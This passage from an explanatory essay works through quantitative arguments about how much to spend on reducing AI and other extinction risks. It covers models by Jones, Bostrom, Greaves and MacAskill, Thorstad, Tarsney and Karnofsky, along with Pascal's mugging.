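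Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the benefit by ten. In the main case, the first dollar of spending then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the corrected equation gives about 8% of GDP a year. The risk has to be 10% for it to give the original 15.8%.

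Even without this correction, Jones found that the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending is five times less effective or the risk is ten times lower. His result therefore cannot survive an error of one order of magnitude, although each one-at-a-time change in the table left the best amount above 5% of GDP.

Effectiveness matters most because it is the least well-known input. Government estimates of the value of life differ by a factor of two or three, and there are at least surveys about the risk, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending reduces that risk. Jones draws the effectiveness parameter, ξ, evenly from 0 to 0.99, so only about 1% of his simulations have a value below 0.01. Someone who thought spending might well be 50 or 500 times less effective than in the main case would get an optimal spending level of zero far more often.

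The two analyses also make different assumptions about effectiveness. Scaled down to $34 billion, Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by between one in 12,000 and one in 2,400. Jones's main case implies that the first $34 billion would lower the risk of extinction from AI by about one in 250,000. The break-even probability, one in 100,000, lies between these estimates. The first few billion dollars may do much more good than Jones's equation implies, because the world spends so little on AI safety that cheap opportunities probably remain.

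Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk. This figure is the value of eliminating the risk completely, in a model where AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and is not evidence that spending money can eliminate it.

### If nobody can estimate the effect

An obvious objection is that nobody can supply the figure for risk reduction per dollar that all these calculations need. Shulman and Thornley concede that they have not fully defended their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them.

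This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. It also makes the requirement sound easier to meet than it is. If the risk is 1.85%, a catastrophe would otherwise happen in about 18 or 19 of those 1,000 worlds, and the programme has to prevent one of those catastrophes. If the risk is a tenth of that, the programme has to prevent more than half of them.

Another reply is that the estimate only has to be on the right side of the break-even point. This reply is strong for the $10 billion AI programme, which needs a risk reduction of one in 65,000, but weak for spending several percent of GDP. Declining to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that spends nothing is acting as if the reduction were below break-even.

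For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley can avoid speculative forecasts. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the case for the AI programme has to rely on its low break-even point.

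### What people would gain from AI

The calculations so far have counted only the dangers of AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Suppose advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year is therefore worthwhile if six times the yearly risk is less than 10%, meaning the risk is below about 1.7%.

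A twofold error in the estimated risk can change whether people should run the AI at all. In one version of the model, people facing a 1% yearly risk of extinction should run it for 40 years. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never run it.

The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists describe with a parameter γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The next table shows the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting in a second version of the model.

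| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Lowering γ to about 1 raises it by 30 points. Longer lives also make a large difference, because extra wealth brings diminishing returns but avoiding death from disease is worth as much as avoiding death from AI. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's work by adding economic growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking high risks.

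### Where speed gives way to delay

Jones left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on that option in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), again considering only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching AI now or never launching it. People have 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

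One reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The simple model does ignore how the gains are shared. It shows when average life expectancy rises, but a higher average doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable.

The limit is much lower when people can wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. Waiting is better if the present risk is above

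(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The next table shows results from this formula and some of the waiting times Bostrom finds best. Discounting means giving less weight to years of life further in the future.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Wait if risk exceeds | The same, with 3% discounting | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 43% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | None | 14 years |
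| 10% | 19% | 15% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

*The waiting times are without discounting.*

A twofold error in estimating how fast safety work reduces risk can change whether people should wait or launch. At a 20% risk, they should wait eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, but launch immediately if it cuts the risk by only 5% a year. The mistake would make little difference, however, because launching immediately gives an expected 1,120 years of life and waiting eight months adds less than one year.

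Errors far from the threshold lose the most expected years of life. If the risk is 80% and halves every year, launching now gives 280 expected years, while waiting 4.6 years gives about 1,210. Needless delay also loses years. If the risk is 5% and safety work makes no progress, waiting ten years cuts the expected total from 1,330 years to about 1,045.

Bostrom notes that the best time to launch AI would hardly change if life afterward were 1,000 or 10,000 times better, because people would still want the best chance of living to see it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, waiting is better when the risk is above 34%, even if the benefit is infinite. A much smaller benefit does matter. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the 19% threshold in the table drops to about 6%.

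The prospect of very long lives also strengthens the case for spending on safety. One percentage point of extinction risk reduces each person's expected life by about five months if they have 40 years left, but by 14 years if a successful launch would give them 1,400. A programme that lowers the risk without slowing AI therefore becomes far more valuable, but delay also becomes more harmful.

Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a late pause is better if stronger models make safety research more productive, and an early one is better if much of the danger would come before the later date or if existing safety knowledge is losing its value.

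A pause can raise the total risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with each step in development. If all the risk builds up with time at a constant underlying rate, slower development increases the total by lengthening exposure, even while safety knowledge grows steadily.

The old and the seriously ill gain most from an early launch, because many of them would die during a delay. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's case for speed and calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

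Bostrom does not think his models are enough to decide policy, because a real pause may go wrong. It could shift development towards less careful countries, become a permanent ban, or let chips and algorithms keep improving, which would make progress more sudden once the pause ends.

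## Expected value over the long-term future

Counting only people alive today leaves out future generations, who may outnumber the living by many orders of magnitude if humanity survives. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that even an extremely small reduction in extinction risk would therefore have enormous expected value. On figures that other philosophers have since used, that value could be overestimated by more than 13 orders of magnitude and the argument would still hold. But almost all of that margin disappears if humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction every century, because humanity could then expect to survive only about four more centuries.

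### The number of future lives

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend the view that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They estimate how many people could live in several possible futures, some of which include digital minds, or conscious computer programs. They think such minds may be possible and would count morally.

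| Future | Duration | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10^34 | 10^45 |

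The expected number of lives is an average over these futures, weighted by probability, and most of it comes from the largest ones. A one in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the average, while an even chance that humanity dies out soon only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable estimate. They also test their argument with 10^18 and with 10^14, the estimate when digital minds and space settlement are given no weight.

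They then compare spending to reduce extinction risk with spending on malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows their estimates of the future lives saved per $100.

| Spending | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

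AI safety spending saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets on the lowest estimate of future population and 40 trillion times as many on the highest, margins of 3.6 and 13.6 orders of magnitude. On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets, though pandemic preparation saves only slightly fewer.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their AI figures. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001% and the future held only 10^14 lives, spending on AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than malaria nets would save. They call that combination of estimates unreasonable, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

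But with 10^24 future lives, spending on AI safety could be a million times less effective than assumed and still save 40 million times as many lives in expectation as the same amount spent on bed nets.

### A constant risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning and the moral importance of future people, but still disputes the conclusion. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), he starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

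V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

The terms shrink by a constant factor, like the doubling times in the AI 2027 model, and add up to

V = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive it, this century and the later ones together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

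f × r × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on r, the risk per century. When r is higher, the cut prevents extinction more often, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century, however long the universe could support life.

Under this model, AI safety spending beats malaria nets by a much smaller margin. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. With ten billion lives and a constant total risk of 20% each century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. The $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100, which is only twice as many as malaria nets save. The possible populations of the Milky Way make no difference, because humanity would almost never last long enough to reach them.

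A discount rate that gives less weight to people merely because they live later has a similar effect. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest rate of this kind, though most moral philosophers reject such discounting.

### More valuable centuries and lasting safety

Halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving one of 2%, so comparing equal fractions may be unfair. Comparing equal numbers of percentage points makes a high risk look worse for the argument. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.

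The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people live in them. Thorstad considers cases where the value of a century grows linearly, quadratically or cubically over time. Cubic growth would apply if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Square | Cube |
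|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth can restore astronomical values, but only if the risk is low. With cubic growth, the gain is nine orders of magnitude larger if the risk is 0.02% than if it is 20%. People who think extinction is likely therefore have less reason to expect such gains, unless the danger is temporary.

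A measure might also cut the risk by a fraction f in this century and every later one. If the value of a century stays constant at v, this gains f/(1 − f) × v/r, where r is the original risk per century. At an original risk of 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth gains only 0.56v, and a permanent cut of nine tenths gains 45v. Even the larger cut, which would be a remarkable achievement, is worth only 45 centuries of life at today's population.

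### If the danger passes

Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They expect the risk to fall to a low level once people learn to control dangerous technologies. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the yearly danger then falls to a level that leaves a risk of q in each later century, the gain is approximately

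f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/q

The next table gives Thorstad's results for a 20% risk this century that is cut by one-tenth. The later risk falls tenfold from each row to the next.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Making the later risk ten times smaller can raise the gain tenfold. Extending the dangerous period by ten centuries can cancel that increase, because humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving them. The argument therefore holds only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe.

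Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall by several orders of magnitude. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would reduce the risk so much. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when new technology is the greater worry, and it assumes that societies spend optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from hostile AI. Natural risks such as asteroids are a small part of the total: Ord puts them at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

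Thorstad sets aside the important possibility that one advanced AI system could gain enough control to manage other risks, which would make the dangerous period short. The outcome would then depend on the system's goals.

A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, instead challenges the assumption that the risk is constant. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. A constant 20% risk per century puts the probability of surviving that long below one in 10^900,000. Nobody has evidence for a probability that low, and even a small chance of lasting safety changes the calculation completely.

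For example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk is certain to stay constant. Thorstad's formula is correct, but his conclusion depends on near certainty that the risk will stay high.

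### How the effects of an action fade

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long the benefit of preventing extinction would last. It could end with a later catastrophe or with the arrival of another intelligent species, which might have filled humanity's place anyway. Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a combined rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

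Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing extinction risk. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its work for 1,000 years to survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. The $1 million would buy about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by about 2 × 10^−14.

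If humanity stays on Earth and each year provides six billion years of healthy life, the expected gain is roughly

2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 / r = 0.00012 / r

This equals 10,000 when r is about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if such events are rarer than that.

The condition is much easier to meet if people settle space. In Tarsney's main version, they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people. Reducing extinction risk then has a higher expected value than the health programmes if r is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The table shows its value as a multiple of theirs.

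| Events per year (r) | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Between the third and fourth rows, a tenfold fall in r raises the value 10,000-fold. The lower rate gives people ten times as long to benefit, and the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. Where this pattern holds, a 32-fold error in r changes the value as much as a millionfold error in the effect of the original $1 million.

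Thorstad's 20% risk per century is about 0.0022 a year, more than 16 times Tarsney's threshold even with space settlement. But Tarsney deliberately chose a very low figure for the effect of spending. He cites another researcher's estimate, which implies an effect of 10^−7 per $1 million, five million times larger. With that figure, extinction prevention would still come out ahead in the space-settlement model, even at Thorstad's level of risk.

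Tarsney also argues against using a single value for each input. He thinks everyone should give space settlement at least a one in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, give at least a one in 1,000 chance to r being no more than one in a million. At those minimums, the chance of both is one in a million, but that is enough to make preventing extinction 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

Tarsney then adds a one in a million chance that civilisations, if they settle space, will use nearly all the energy of their stars to run digital minds. Bostrom estimated that an average star could support 10^25 happy human lives at once in this way. Adding this possibility raises the advantage over health programmes to at least 160 billion times. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper thought the chance of such a civilisation might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make its contribution to the expected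 value negligible. Tarsney considers that overconfident, but concedes that these probabilities are partly subjective.

### Pulling a rough estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky objects to taking such estimates literally in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He compares a restaurant whose three reviews average five stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, because three reviews could easily be misleading. They start from an expectation of what restaurants are like, called a prior, and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

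If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(M/s² + E/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

M is the centre of the prior, s is its standard deviation, E is the new estimate and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A standard deviation measures spread, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its centre. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the same formula applies to their logarithms.

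Take malaria nets as zero on a logarithmic scale, so that one means ten times as effective. Suppose the prior for other programmes is also centred on zero and has a standard deviation of one. This implies that 95% of programmes fall within a range of four orders of magnitude, which one commenter on Karnofsky's post assumed for charities treating a parasitic disease. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI safety is 4,000 times as effective as nets, or 3.6 on this scale. If its error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the adjusted estimate is

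(0/1 + 3.6/9) / (1/1 + 1/9) = 0.36

That is 2.3 times as effective as nets. The table repeats the calculation for the other population estimates and for smaller and larger errors.

| Standard deviation of the error | 4,000 times nets | 40 million times | 40 trillion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 63 times | 6,300 times | 6.3 million times |
| 3 orders | 2.3 times | 5.8 times | 23 times |
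| 6 orders | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |

In the middle row, raising the future population from 10^14 to 10^24 increases the adjusted estimate only tenfold. Assuming instead a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless would reduce it by only four orders of magnitude. Karnofsky warns that this discount looks cautious but may be much too small.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were three orders of magnitude instead of one, the 23 in the table would become more than six million. The figures are medians, but the longtermist argument uses expected values, which are about 11 times higher in the middle row because the distribution has a long upper tail.

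In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but thought this bell-shaped prior was wrong for cases involving extreme outcomes. A prior with a fatter tail would give a higher probability to a programme being millions of times better than usual. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write down the right prior, and preferred to rely partly on intuition and on several independent lines of evidence.

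### When an action could make things worse

The adjustment so far concerns how much good a programme does. A separate problem is that it might do harm. Suppose a safety programme has a probability q of lowering extinction risk by x, and otherwise raises it by x. If the future is worth V, the expected gain is

V × x × (2q − 1)

The expected gain is zero at q = 50%, whatever the value of V. At 51%, it is 2% of what it would be if the programme always helped, and at 49% the programme does the same amount of expected harm. Multiplying V by a million makes the gain or loss a million times larger but doesn't change whether the programme is expected to help or harm.

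On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, spending $100 on AI safety saves 100 lives if it always helps. If it helps with probability q and otherwise does equal harm, it still beats malaria nets when q is above 50.0125%. Under a constant 20% risk, the same $100 saves only 0.05 lives if it always helps, and q has to exceed 75%. Larger stakes therefore lower the confidence needed that an action helps, but someone still needs evidence that it is more likely to help than harm.

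It can be unclear whether a real measure would make the long-term future better or worse. Thorstad's example is technology for deflecting asteroids. It could save the Earth, but someone using it for mining or war might send an asteroid towards the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future. Such people might have supported spreading Christianity by force and missed the importance of science.

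Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Its supporters have specific reasons to expect it to help, whereas the distant effects of an everyday choice, such as where to shop, are equally unpredictable either way and plausibly cancel out. But someone may only be able to narrow q to a range, such as 49% to 51%. With 10^24 future lives, spending $100 could then save 20 billion expected lives or lose 20 billion. On some theories of rational choice, neither spending the money nor keeping it would be better.

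Whether the expected value is positive or negative also depends on ethics. If future lives would be bad on average, preventing extinction does harm. Some philosophers hold that failing to create happy people harms nobody, so the loss of future lives adds little or nothing to the badness of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also leave a large population living under a permanent dictatorship or under AI with harmful goals. Preventing that would be good on many more ethical views than preventing extinction, though doing so still requires knowing which actions make such outcomes less likely.

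### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Maximizing expected value can lead to choices that seem absurd, even when the expected values are accurate. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a million people on average, but it almost certainly saves no one, and the 1,000 die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks such gambles above the certain option once the prize is large enough.

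In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little Pascal believes him, the stranger can raise the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2020) retells the story with a mugger who cites research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

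Karnofsky's adjustment is one way to justify refusing the mugger. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the mugger's offer has an estimated value of X with a standard error that is also X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). An offer of 10 is worth about 0.1 and an offer of 1,000 only about 0.001, so larger promises deserve less weight.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, finds that discounting tiny probabilities for estimation error gives Pascal only limited protection against muggers who promise huge rewards. People who are equally likely to judge a tiny probability ten times too high or ten times too low will overestimate it on average. If the true figure is 10^−15, guesses of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 average about 3.7 × 10^−15. Pascal should therefore discount his estimates, but in Russell's model the discount is always finite,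 so a large enough promise can still outweigh it. Pascal should also revise unusually low estimates upwards, which may mean accepting offers from the muggers who seem least honest.

Greaves and MacAskill think the case for reducing extinction risk need not rely on such extreme probabilities. In their AI example, spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to avoid a risk of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. But at the same rate as in the AI example, an individual's $10,000 donation has only a one in ten billion chance of making the difference.

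Greaves and MacAskill also argue that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. They consider a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble has a 1% lower chance of winning than the one before, but a vastly larger prize. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. Unless their preferences are circular, anyone who prefers the first option to the last must at some step refuse a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. Greaves and MacAskill take this as a reason to distrust intuitions about small probabilities, but they still consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

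Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on extreme outcomes by ignoring the best and worst ones until the preferred option changes. On his cautious inputs, reducing extinction risk could lose its advantage once we ignore outcomes with a combined probability of about 10^−18. Someone who expects space settlement and lasting safety, and thinks $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten million, might have to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 10^−8 or more before their preference changed. Tarsney has also proposed a rule that sometimes lets people disregard tiny probabilities. He thinks the rule probably still requires them to favour reducing extinction risk, but that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.
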